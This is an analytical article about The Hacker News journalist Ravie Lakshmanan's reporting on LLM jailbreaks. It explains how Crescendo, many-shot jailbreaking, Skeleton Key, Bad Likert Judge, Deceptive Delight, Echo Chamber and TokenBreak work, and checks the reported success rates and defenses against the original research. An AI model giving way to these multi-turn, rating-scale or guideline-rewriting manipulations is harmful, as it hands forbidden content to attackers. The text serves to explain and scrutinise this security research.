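# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on LLM jailbreak techniques

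## Lakshmanan's jailbreak articles and how they are built

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist who covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, a trade news site. His coverage includes *jailbreaks*, which are inputs or conversations that get a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Security companies and academic groups publish reports on new jailbreaks, usually giving each one a memorable name and often including a success rate. The Hacker News turns these reports into short articles. The one on a jailbreak called Bad Likert Judge is about 500 words long, and many readers will see nothing else of the research.

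According to his undated personal page, Lakshmanan took a bachelor's degree in computer science, worked as a programmer for Infosys and the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and later earned a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science at Columbia University. He then reported for the trade magazine Financial Planning and for The Next Web, a technology news site. The page lists him as "Cybersecurity Reporter for The Hacker News" and as a current analyst at Logically, where he researched disinformation, though the Logically post may be out of date. He was still writing for The Hacker News on November 5, 2026, when it published *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* under his byline.

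The Hacker News dates from November 2010, going by the seventh-anniversary post in its *best hacking news site* listing. It has no connection with Hacker News, the start-up investor Y Combinator's discussion forum, although people often confuse the names. On its *About* page, the company calls itself an independent outlet and claims 50 million readers a year, including corporate security chiefs, IT executives and government officials. On the *Contact Us* page, it gives Lakshmanan's address as one of three for news tips, invites press releases from companies and researchers, and offers advertisers paid articles and "native placements".

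### The terms

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they often add further checks around it. The term *guardrails* covers both. One common check is a *content filter*, a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that checks the user's prompt and the model's reply and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak may therefore have to get past both the model's own training and the filter. Researchers can test a model with the filter on or off.

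*Prompt injection* means feeding a model instructions that override its intended behavior. It is *indirect* when the instructions arrive in a document, email or web page that the model reads during a task. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection. The harm depends a good deal on what the model can do besides write. In *When Prompts Go Rogue*, the software security firm JFrog calls an injection "isolated" if the model isn't connected to anything it could act on, because the damage then stays within the text it produces. If the model can run commands or make decisions, JFrog calls the injection "integrated" and treats it as a potentially severe security problem.

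The Hacker News does not keep "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" distinct. Its June 2024 article *Prompt Injection Flaw* defines prompt injection as a type of AI jailbreak. About six months later, Lakshmanan's Bad Likert Judge article presented a kind of jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, follows the simpler, ordinary usage, in which "jailbreaks" are techniques that bypass a model's safety guardrails and get it to answer a harmful query. Whichever term a headline uses, it helps to check who supplies the malicious text and whether the model has access to anything beyond the conversation.

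The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden content. The *baseline* is the success rate when researchers make the same requests without the jailbreak. If a model answers 10 of 100 forbidden requests without a jailbreak and 40 of the same 100 with one, the baseline is 10% and the ASR is 40%. Someone who sees only the ASR cannot tell how much of it is due to the jailbreak, since a poorly guarded model might have answered 35 of the requests anyway.

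### The articles and their bylines

The Hacker News published the eight articles below between March 2024 and August 2025. Most of the dates come from the site's *Jailbreaking* and *AI Safety* category listings. Lakshmanan's name appears before a title only where a copy of the article confirms that he wrote it.

- March 13, 2024: *Researchers Highlight Google's Gemini AI Susceptibility to LLM Threats*, on weaknesses that the AI security firm HiddenLayer found in Google's model.
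- June 27, 2024: *Prompt Injection Flaw in Vanna AI Exposes Databases to RCE Attacks*, on a flaw in a tool for querying databases, with a passage on a jailbreak called Skeleton Key.
- October 23, 2024: Lakshmanan's *Researchers Reveal 'Deceptive Delight' Method to Jailbreak AI Models*, on a jailbreak from Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.
- January 3, 2025: Lakshmanan's *New AI Jailbreak Method 'Bad Likert Judge' Boosts Attack Success Rates by Over 60%*, also on work by Unit 42.
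- April 29, 2025: *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks in Leading AI Systems*, a roundup.
- June 12, 2025: *New TokenBreak Attack Bypasses AI Moderation with Single-Character Text Changes*, on another HiddenLayer finding.
- June 23, 2025: Lakshmanan's *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs Like OpenAI and Google into Generating Harmful Content*, on a method from NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for generative AI.
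- August 9, 2025: *Researchers Uncover GPT-5 Jailbreak and Zero-Click AI Agent Attacks*, which opens with NeuralTrust's use of Echo Chamber against an OpenAI model.

Bylines are hard to check because the site records them inconsistently. The November 2026 article has Lakshmanan's name at the top, but the author field in its metadata contains only "The Hacker News". Automated news aggregators tend to use the metadata and omit the name, while blogs that copy the visible text keep it. Reposts on such blogs confirm that Lakshmanan wrote the Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge articles, and an excerpt in Ground News' *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs Like OpenAI And Google* (2025) does the same for the Echo Chamber article.

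The bylines of the other five articles are unconfirmed. Cyber Tzar's feed entries for two of them, *New TokenBreak Attack Bypasses AI Moderation with Single-Character Text Changes* (2025) and *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025), list only The Hacker News as the author. The aggregator Vumetric's entry for the Vanna article, *Prompt Injection Flaw in Vanna AI Exposes Databases to RCE Attacks* (2024), has a date and an opening but no author, and the listings for the Gemini and GPT-5 articles have no author either. Lakshmanan may well have written all five. They closely resemble the confirmed articles, but any article from the same newsroom might, so it is safer to attribute them to The Hacker News.

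Two of the eight articles fit the word "jailbreak" in different ways. The April 2025 roundup begins with two true jailbreaks that the CERT Coordination Center, a body that handles reports of software vulnerabilities, had described in an advisory. One puts the request in a story within a story. The other first asks the model how it should *not* reply, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions.

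TokenBreak targets the content filter rather than the model's own training, though The Hacker News (2025) filed its article on the attack under "AI Jailbreaking". The article reported HiddenLayer's finding that small spelling changes alter how some classifiers split text into tokens, the fragments that language software works with. The classifier then lets through malicious text that the model behind it can still understand. The attack worked against classifiers using two common ways of splitting text, byte pair encoding and WordPiece, but failed against those using a third, Unigram. Defenders can therefore counter it simply by choosing a filter that uses Unigram.

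The Hacker News' labels are generally a poor guide to its jailbreak coverage. Its *Jailbreaking* category lists the Gemini, Bad Likert Judge and Echo Chamber articles but omits Deceptive Delight and TokenBreak, which appeared in the same period. Related stories also appear under other headings, such as *Large Language Models*, which includes a December 2024 story on prompt injection in the DeepSeek chatbot and an April 2025 story on Lovable, an app-building service that the security firm Guardio Labs found unusually easy to manipulate into generating scam pages. The site seems never to have run a separate article on Skeleton Key or many-shot jailbreaking, two of the better-known methods of 2024.

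Articles about newly named jailbreaks also seem to have stopped after August 2025. In the second half of 2026, The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* category was instead filled with articles about attacks on AI agents and assistants that can reach a user's accounts and files, such as Meta's Muse, Microsoft's Copilot and Atlassian's Rovo. One of the year's larger stories did involve a jailbreak, but the article was about a government order, and the method had no public name. On June 13, The Hacker News reported that Anthropic was disabling its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic thought officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

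### The order of an article

The Bad Likert Judge article closely follows the site's usual structure. It has 14 paragraphs, not counting the closing invitation to follow the site on social media.

The article opens with "Cybersecurity researchers", as do six of the eight articles in the list, and announces a new technique for getting past an LLM's guardrails. The second paragraph names the technique, the company and all six researchers, which is enough to find the original report. Two paragraphs quoted from Unit 42 then explain the method. The researchers ask the target model to act as a judge and rate the harmfulness of responses on a Likert scale, the graded scale used in opinion surveys. They then ask it to write examples that match the ratings, and the example for the highest rating may contain the forbidden content.

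Lakshmanan then gives two paragraphs of background, without quoting anyone. He introduces prompt injection and many-shot jailbreaking and mentions two earlier attacks, Crescendo and Deceptive Delight. These are the only paragraphs in which he explains the field in his own words, and his terminology is loosest here. He classifies Crescendo, which works over several exchanges, as many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a single long prompt.

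The article then returns to Unit 42. One paragraph restates the method. Two more explain that the researchers tested it on six models from six companies, across eight categories of forbidden content, and that it raised the attack success rate by an average of more than 60% over a baseline of "plain attack prompts". Lakshmanan again quotes the researchers, this time for their assessment, and gives their recommended defense, content filtering.

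After reporting the news, the article ends with three paragraphs about an investigation by The Guardian, introduced with "The development comes days after". The Guardian found that hidden text on a web page could distort the summaries that ChatGPT's search tool produced. This is a different kind of attack on a different kind of product, unrelated to Unit 42 or rating scales. The only link between the two stories is that they came out within days of each other.

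Of the article's 14 paragraphs, six are quotations, six paraphrase Unit 42 or The Guardian, and the other two give background. Lakshmanan offers no opinion on whether the technique is important or the tests were sound. The article includes no comment from outside experts or from the six companies whose models Unit 42 tested. It condenses the researchers' account, keeping their choice of tests and their advice to defenders unchanged. Readers can check the quotations word for word against the original. Errors are more likely in the paraphrase and the background.

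Companies often share their research directly with the site. The phrase "in a report shared with The Hacker News" appears in the articles on Echo Chamber and TokenBreak and in one from November 2026. The first sentence of the November article links to the full report by the security firm Check Point. HiddenLayer, NeuralTrust and Palo Alto Networks all sell security, so they have a commercial interest in the attention that a named attack attracts. These articles seldom include anyone without such an interest, though that interest is no reason to think the companies' results are false.

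The Deceptive Delight article follows the same plan with small changes. It gives the success rate in the second paragraph, and later quotes the researchers' caution that their findings are not evidence that AI is "inherently insecure or unsafe". Lakshmanan then offers a rare judgment of his own, that it is "unlikely that LLMs will ever be completely immune to jailbreaks and hallucinations". He may be right, but the evidence he gives is a study of how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, which supports the claim about hallucinations but not the one about jailbreaks. The study closes the article, as The Guardian's story closes the Bad Likert Judge article, and its use here shows how easily readers can mistake the extra story for confirmation of the main one.

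Sometimes the extra material is itself a jailbreak that the headline doesn't name. The TokenBreak article ends with the Yearbook Attack, a method from the security firm Straiker that hides a request in an innocent-looking acronym and reportedly worked on models from seven companies. In the Vanna article, a passage on Skeleton Key interrupts the account of the database flaw.

Some of the site's 2026 articles depart from the plan and contain more reporting. In August the security company Adversa AI published an attack that could make the Grok chatbot send a user's data to an outside server, but its write-up gave no success rate. The Hacker News questioned the company and printed its answers. Adversa AI gave the exact version of Grok and reported a single successful reproduction on August 19 and a 40% success rate over 20 attempts since June. The listing does not show who wrote the article.

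## Checking how a method is explained

The articles often explain a new jailbreak by comparing it with an older one. Three of these, Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key, became public between April and June 2024, and their discoverers published detailed accounts of them. Readers can check the comparisons against those accounts, since several confuse methods that work quite differently.

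### Crescendo

Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak, meaning the attacker spreads it over several exchanges. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* while working at Microsoft. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the forbidden subject, then asks for a little more each time, usually by referring to something the model just wrote. If the model refuses, the attacker rewords the last message and carries on. Most of the researchers' tasks took fewer than five messages.

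The method works because a model's reply depends on the whole conversation, especially the model's own recent text. The researchers measured the effect on Meta's Llama 2 70B, using a three-message conversation meant to end in a paragraph containing a swear word. The second message had a 36.2% chance of success when sent alone and a 99.99% chance when sent after the first. The third message then succeeded 99.9% of the time when it referred back to the model's own text, but less than 1% of the time when it named the swear word instead. The researchers inferred success from the first word of the reply, which is a rough measure, but the differences are very large.

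### Many-shot jailbreaking

In machine learning, a "shot" is a worked example included in the prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking uses up to hundreds of them. The attacker writes a long, invented conversation in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, and puts the real question at the end. The attacker then sends the whole conversation at once, "as a single query" (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, 2024).

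The company behind most of that research summarized it in Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Its explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any retraining. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. In between, the effect follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K$$

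Here *P* is the probability of the harmful answer, *n* is the number of examples, and *C*, *α* and *K* are constants that depend on the model and the task. The left side is an average over many forbidden questions. It is zero when the harmful answer is certain and rises as the answer becomes less likely. If *K* is zero, each doubling of *n* shrinks the left side by the same proportion. If *α* is also 0.5, quadrupling *n* halves the left side.

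The formula also shows why the problem is hard to fix with training. When Anil and colleagues trained models to resist the attack, *C* rose but *α* barely changed, so an attacker could still succeed with a longer prompt. Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve, which suggests that a model unable to learn from harmful examples might also learn less from useful ones. Larger models tended to need fewer examples.

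The standard version of the attack requires API access to a model, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history, while Crescendo works in an ordinary chat window.

### Skeleton Key

Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* explains that in a Skeleton Key attack, the attacker asks the model to add to its guidelines rather than drop them. Under the new rule, the model answers every request and puts a warning before anything harmful instead of refusing. The attacker may offer a respectable reason, such as safety research. Once the model agrees, the attacker can ask for forbidden content openly.

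Microsoft calls this a multi-turn strategy because the attacker asks the model to change its rules before making the forbidden request. Crescendo also takes several turns, but the attacker avoids stating the goal and never asks the model to change its rules.

### "Many-shot" and "multi-turn" in four articles

In its June 2024 article on the Vanna AI flaw, The Hacker News referred to "a many-shot jailbreak or multi-turn jailbreak (aka Crescendo)" and described a conversation that starts harmlessly and moves step by step toward a prohibited goal. That is a fair description of Crescendo, but the article treats many-shot jailbreaking as just another name for the same technique.

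In his October 2024 article on Deceptive Delight, Lakshmanan explicitly equated multi-turn jailbreaks with many-shot jailbreaks, referring to "multi-turn jailbreak (aka many-shot jailbreak) methods like Crescendo". Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, the research he was reporting, defines multi-turn jailbreaks and gives Crescendo as an example, but never uses the term "many-shot". The rest of Lakshmanan's sentence is also confusing because, read literally, it attributes to Crescendo the trick of placing an unsafe topic among harmless ones, which is how Deceptive Delight works.

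The Hacker News repeated the mistake in its January 2025 article on Bad Likert Judge, this time in a definition. The article described many-shot jailbreaking as a series of prompts that "gradually nudge" a model toward a malicious response. It gave Crescendo and Deceptive Delight as examples, but neither relies on the long list of invented answers that many-shot jailbreaking uses.

The original report, Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge*, treated the methods separately. Its passage on multi-turn attacks mentions the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the model's attention and a series of prompts that gradually steer it. Lakshmanan's definition follows that passage closely but labels it "many-shot". Unit 42 covers many-shot jailbreaking in a separate paragraph, credits it to Anthropic, and presents Crescendo elsewhere as an example of a multi-turn attack. Unit 42's description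 of many-shot jailbreaking as sending "many rounds of prompts" is a little loose and could suggest a real conversation, but the site had already been using the terms interchangeably for six months before that report came out.

The word "shot" may have contributed to the confusion. Security researchers sometimes use it to mean a single attempt or message, so "many-shot" can sound like "many messages". Russinovich and colleagues even call many-shot jailbreaking the best "single-shot jailbreak" of its time. They treated it as a different method from Crescendo and compared the two on 50 forbidden tasks. Crescendo's average success rate was 56.2% on GPT-4, against 37.0% for many-shot jailbreaking, and 82.6% on Gemini Pro, against 35.4%. The comparison may not be entirely fair to many-shot jailbreaking, because its code was not public and the researchers had to rebuild it using examples from another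 dataset.

The Hacker News' *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs* finally distinguished multi-turn from many-shot jailbreaking in June 2025. Lakshmanan described them in separate paragraphs and correctly explained that a many-shot attacker fills the prompt with questions and answers so that the model continues the pattern. He was slightly inaccurate in treating Crescendo as the name for multi-turn attacks in general, when it is only one of them, and in writing of "several" questions, when a many-shot attack can need hundreds. This is the article to use for a short explanation from the site.

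### Different defenses

The distinction matters most to anyone trying to stop these attacks, because a many-shot attack arrives complete in one prompt and a defense can work on that prompt alone. Limiting prompt length would prevent the attack entirely, but Anthropic wanted users to keep the benefits of long inputs. Anil and colleagues had more success with warnings placed before and after the prompt. Against prompts with 205 examples, the warnings cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one category of forbidden requests, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings also made the model less useful.

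A filter that checks one message at a time may miss Crescendo because no single message is a threat. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that its standard prompt filters missed the attack at first for this reason. It then gave its existing detectors, unchanged, the earlier conversation as well, which "significantly reduced" Crescendo's effectiveness. Microsoft published no figures for the improvement.

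A defense can therefore look strong against single prompts and still fail in a conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues examined one such defense, called circuit breakers, in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its internal processing when that processing is heading toward harmful output. Earlier research had found that the defense reduced the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time. That figure is approximate because an LLM judge scored the attacks, and such judges did not always apply the researchers' definition of success. The researchers also carried out five attacks by hand to check that the method worked.

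In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote that they knew of no defense against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account of its input filter a year earlier, although they may have meant only defenses in the research literature.

Someone who relied on the January 2025 definition could easily choose the wrong protection. A limit on prompt length would probably do nothing against Bad Likert Judge, which usually takes two to four messages. Russinovich and colleagues point out that a service that keeps no conversation history is naturally more resistant to Crescendo. Such a service would still be open to a many-shot prompt.

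### "Prompt injection" and "jailbreak"

Between June 2024 and January 2025, the site reversed its account of which of these terms includes the other. That is easier to defend, because Microsoft has also used the words both ways.

In a June 4, 2024 post, Microsoft divided jailbreaks into "classic" jailbreaks, which an authorized user carries out, and indirect prompt injection. The Hacker News apparently drew on this post three weeks later, since its description of indirect attacks has almost the same wording, including the examples of incoming emails and editable documents. Classifying prompt injection as a type of jailbreak was therefore a reasonable reading of Microsoft's explanation.

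Later that month, Microsoft opened its Skeleton Key post by saying that jailbreaks are "also known as direct prompt injection attacks", which makes them a type of prompt injection. The January article's classification fits this usage. It is fair to criticize the site for not telling readers that the terms overlap, but it did not create the inconsistency. By contrast, neither Microsoft nor Unit 42 used "many-shot" as another name for "multi-turn" in the reports behind these articles.

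### What the Skeleton Key passage leaves out

The June 2024 article has five paragraphs on Skeleton Key, three of them quotations from Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure and one of Crescendo's inventors. The Hacker News introduced the method by writing that Crescendo's approach "can be extended further" to carry it out. But in the quotations that follow, Russinovich contrasts Crescendo, where the attacker has to ask indirectly, with Skeleton Key, where the user can ask for forbidden content outright. The site also calls the two different in its own paraphrase, so a careful reader can correct the introduction from the rest of the passage.

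The omissions are harder to notice. The article explains that the model updates its guidelines and then complies, but it never mentions the warning. The warning is central to the method because the attacker presents the new rule as a safer way of answering.

Nor does the article name any of the models involved. Microsoft tested the method in April and May 2024 and listed seven models on which it worked:

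- Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct
- Google's Gemini Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo
- OpenAI's GPT-4o
- Mistral Large
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus
- Cohere's Command R+ (spelled "Commander R Plus" in the post)

The tests covered subjects such as explosives, bioweapons, self-harm and racism, and Microsoft reported that all seven models complied fully, with the warning attached. GPT-4 resisted unless the attacker put the new rule in the system message, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Most software built on GPT-4 did not let ordinary users do this. Microsoft did not publish a success rate or the number of attempts, so readers can tell that the method worked on these models but not how reliably. The results are more than two years old, so they don't show whether current models are vulnerable.

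The article has nothing on disclosure or fixes either. Microsoft shared its findings with the affected companies before publication, but its post does not cover how they responded. For models hosted on its Azure cloud service, Microsoft used Prompt Shields, a tool that detects and blocks this type of attack. It also updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its free testing toolkit, so that other developers could check their own systems. Microsoft gave no measurements of how well the protections worked.

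The Hacker News also omitted Microsoft's statement that Skeleton Key does not by itself let an attacker read another user's data or take control of a system. It described Skeleton Key in the middle of an article about a flaw that did let attackers run commands on a computer, so a reader could easily assume that Skeleton Key carried the same risk.

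## Checking the success rates against the original reports

All three of Lakshmanan's confirmed jailbreak articles give success rates, and he copied the numbers accurately. But he left out much of what a reader needs to interpret them, and one figure he quoted was wrong in the original report.

### Deceptive Delight

In a Deceptive Delight attack, the attacker asks the model for a story that connects a forbidden topic with harmless ones, then asks for more detail on each topic. The attacker can also send a third message to ask only about the forbidden topic. The researchers think the harmless topics distract the model from the forbidden one.

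Unit 42 wrote 40 unsafe topics and five versions of the attack for each. It ran every version five times on eight models, for a total of 8,000 attempts. A language model rated each response from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was. An attempt counted as successful if the response scored at least 3 on both. The average success rate was 64.6%, almost 59 percentage points above the 5.8% baseline, which Unit 42 measured by putting the same topics to the models directly.

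The 8,000 cases cover only 40 topics, each tried 25 times on every model. The repetition shows how reliably the attack works on those topics, but gives little evidence about others. Unit 42 acknowledged that its choice of topics may have biased the results for different kinds of harmful content.

Lakshmanan reported the 64.6% success rate, the eight models and the 40 topics. He omitted the baseline, the use of an LLM judge and the fact that Unit 42 had switched off all content filters. The missing baseline matters little, because the models do normally refuse such requests, as a reader might assume. Leaving out the filters matters more, because the 64.6% measures only how well the models' own training held up, and a product with a filter in front of the model might block many of the same attempts.

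These details would have fitted in a short news article. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers* included all three, as well as the range across models (48% to 80.6%). ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models* also gave the baseline.

The passing score also makes a large difference. When Unit 42 counted only responses that scored 5 on both scales, the success rate fell sharply on every model. For this reason, it called such estimates "inherently subjective". Lakshmanan reported that harmfulness rose by 21% and quality by 33% between the second and third messages, but these numbers are hard to use without the scale. They are relative changes in an average score, so a 21% rise could be from 3.0 to about 3.6. He also wrote that the third message had the highest success rate "in all models", but Unit 42 had written "usually".

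### Bad Likert Judge

Bad Likert Judge has a model rate harmful text and then write examples to match the ratings. Unit 42 says this works because a model that can grade harmful content must already have learned what it looks like.

Unit 42 built a set of 1,440 cases across eight categories and tried them on six models, first as plain requests and then with the jailbreak. Another LLM scored the responses. Unit 42 checked this LLM's scores against human scores and found them 85% accurate. About 15 of every 100 responses it scored as successful were not, and it missed about 17 of every 100 real successes. The first error raises the measured success rate and the second lowers it, so the averages could be roughly right even though many individual scores were wrong.

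In its summary, Unit 42 reported that the jailbreak raised the success rate by "more than 60%" on average, but in its results section it gave the increase as "over 75 percentage points". Lakshmanan used the first figure, which is more defensible.

The second, an average rise of 75 points, is impossible because the average rise cannot exceed the average final rate, even if every model refused every plain request. Captions in Unit 42's report give final rates of 81%, 72%, 73%, 74%, 32% and 77% for the six models, an average of about 68%. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* puts the average at 71.6%.

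The captions and the summary charts also differ for some models. Model 5's rate is 32% in its caption, but SC Media gave 36.9%. Model 6's rate is 77% in its caption and 87.6% in the charts. This is probably because the charts leave out one of the eight categories, system prompt leakage, in which the attacker tries to make a model reveal its developer's instructions. The jailbreak failed completely in that category on five of the six models, which lowers any average that includes it. On Model 2, every other category reached at least 75%, but the average in the caption is 72%.

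Leaving out that category and weighting the other seven equally gives these approximate results:

| Model | Baseline | Final rate in caption | Final rate without leakage | Rise without leakage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 81% | 78% | 78 |
| 2 | 1% | 72% | 82% | 81 |
| 3 | 4% | 73% | 83% | 80 |
| 4 | 3% | 74% | 85% | 82 |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 37% | 31 |
| 6 | 59% | 77% | 88% | 28 |
| Average | 12% | 68% | 75% | 63 |

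The recalculated rises fit Unit 42's comments that Model 4's success rate increased the most, by more than 80 points, and Model 6's the least. Model 4's rate could not have risen by more than 80 points to reach only 74%, so the captions alone cannot explain that comment.

The average rise is then about 63 points, which fits "more than 60%". The average final rate is about 75%, so Unit 42 probably mistook the final rate for the rise when it wrote "over 75 percentage points". Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* gave the number both as a 75% increase and as a 75% success rate, the second of which may be correct by accident.

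Lakshmanan did not specify whether his 60% was in percentage points or relative to the baseline. A 60% relative rise from a baseline of 12% would reach only about 19%, but the actual increase was closer to sixfold. Unit 42 used the same ambiguous wording in its summary, but its results section and charts show that it was comparing rates in percentage points.

The jailbreak extracted developers' instructions every time on Model 1 and never on the other models. The article also lists this category, system prompt leakage, among those immediately after the 60% figure, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the jailbreak was good at it. Including that category lowers the average rise to about 58 points.

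### The content filter figure

In The Hacker News, Lakshmanan quoted Unit 42's statement that content filters cut the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. That figure is also impossible, because the highest success rate on any model without filters was 87.6%.

Unit 42 may have meant a relative reduction of 89.2%. If so, filters would have cut the average success rate from 75% to about 8%, which is at least plausible. SC Media and Techopedia printed the figure as a plain percentage, but neither explained the change, and they may have just dropped the word "points".

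Unit 42 made the mistake, which appears twice in its report. Lakshmanan quoted it without comment, as did Montalbano in *‘Bad Likert Judge’ Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs*, written for the security news site Dark Reading. Unit 42 repeated the figure in a later report. The advice to use content filters doesn't depend on the exact number, but 89.2 points is not a reliable estimate of how much protection a filter provides.

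### The six named companies

Lakshmanan wrote that the tested models came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. In its report, Unit 42 identified them only as Models 1 to 6 and said it left out their names to avoid creating false impressions about particular providers.

Montalbano named the same companies, except that she wrote "Azure", Microsoft's cloud service, instead of Microsoft, so the list wasn't unique to The Hacker News. It may have come from an earlier version of the report or from Unit 42 directly. It may also have come from the report's pointers to widely used content filters, since all six companies offer filtering tools. None of these explanations is confirmed, and the list may be correct.

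Even a correct list would not show which company's model produced which result, because Unit 42 had anonymized the models. Lakshmanan did not mention this. Model 6 answered 59.4% of the plain requests, while Model 1 refused them all, and an average across six companies hides that difference.

### Echo Chamber in June 2025

An Echo Chamber attack starts with harmless-looking text that hints at the forbidden subject. The attacker lets the model fill in what is missing, then keeps asking it to expand on parts of its own replies, so the attacker never has to state the forbidden request.

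NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports success rates above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, and about 80% for misinformation and self-harm. It reports only that the rates for profanity and illegal activity were above 40%.

Lakshmanan's article in The Hacker News gave the first two results but left out the third, so his readers saw the six categories where the attack did best and not the two where it did worst. The omission of illegal activity is serious for a cybersecurity site, whose readers are likely to care more about help with crimes than about offensive language.

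He also identified the models only as OpenAI's and Google's. NeuralTrust's summary names three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano) and two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite). Several of these are small, cheap versions rather than the companies' most capable models of the time. SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* named all five and included the lower rates, but it changed "approximately 80%" to "greater than 80%", which is less accurate than Lakshmanan's "nearly 80%".

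The original report has problems that neither article mentioned. NeuralTrust says it made 200 attempts on each model, but the test it describes, with ten attempts for each combination of two opening texts and eight categories, adds up to 160. The results section refers to "two leading LLMs", but the summary lists five. The report gives no baseline rate, only one example of a model refusing a direct request, and doesn't explain who or what judged the responses.

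The report also covers only 20 to 25 attempts per category on each model, so one more success would raise a model's rate in that category by four or five points. The report is reasonable evidence that the attack worked often on some models in 2025, but it isn't detailed enough for a precise comparison with other jailbreaks.

### Echo Chamber in the later paper

NeuralTrust's researchers later ran a more careful test with an outside academic. They tried 12 harmful tasks on seven models from OpenAI and Google and reported the results in *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025), which is dated November 2025 and was released in January 2026. All seven models refused every task when asked directly, so the baseline success rate was zero.

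Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time. Crescendo, Microsoft's gradual multi-turn attack, managed 28.6%, and DAN, an older single-message jailbreak that tells a model to act as if it had no rules, managed 9.5%. The rates for Echo Chamber varied greatly by model:

| Model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.5% | 25.0% |
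| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16.7% | 25.0% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. Echo Chamber's rate matches 36 successes in 80 attempts, which would be one result per task on each model with four results missing. Crescendo's rate matches 24 successes in the full 84. The paper does not explain the missing results, though it mentions that the model running the attacks sometimes refused to cooperate. If all four were failures, Echo Chamber's rate would be 42.9%, still well above Crescendo's. The result for GPT-5 mini is based on two successes in 11 attempts.

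Crescendo still did better than Echo Chamber on fraud tasks, at 66.7% against 50.0%, and neither attack ever produced the requested computer virus. Echo Chamber's success rate for misinformation was 25%, far below the roughly 80% NeuralTrust had reported in June. The drop shows that a category label such as "misinformation" is a poor guide to how difficult the requests are, but not that the attack had become less effective, because the two tests used different tasks and mostly different models.

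Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the automated attacks, judged the results and was also one of the targets. To reduce false positives, the researchers added a second judging step with written descriptions of success and failure for each task, and checked the highest-scoring results by hand.

They had also tried the attack manually on five models, and that test looks much more alarming, with success on 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. However, they allowed themselves up to four attempts at each and often edited and resent a message after a refusal. Retries like these can transform a success rate. If an attack has a probability *p* of working on each independent attempt, its chance of working at least once in *k* attempts is

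$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attack has a 45% chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of four attempts will succeed about 91% of the time. One article could therefore report a 91% success rate and another 45% for the same attack.

### Questions to ask about a success rate

The first figure to check is the baseline, which is how often a model answers the same requests without the jailbreak. Bad Likert Judge had its highest success rate, 87.6%, on Model 6, but it raised the rate less there than on any other model because Model 6 already answered most plain requests.

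The exact version and size of the models tested also matter. In the later Echo Chamber paper, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was more than four times the rate on GPT-5 nano, and "OpenAI and Google's models" could describe either. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so applying the rates to current models would require a new test.

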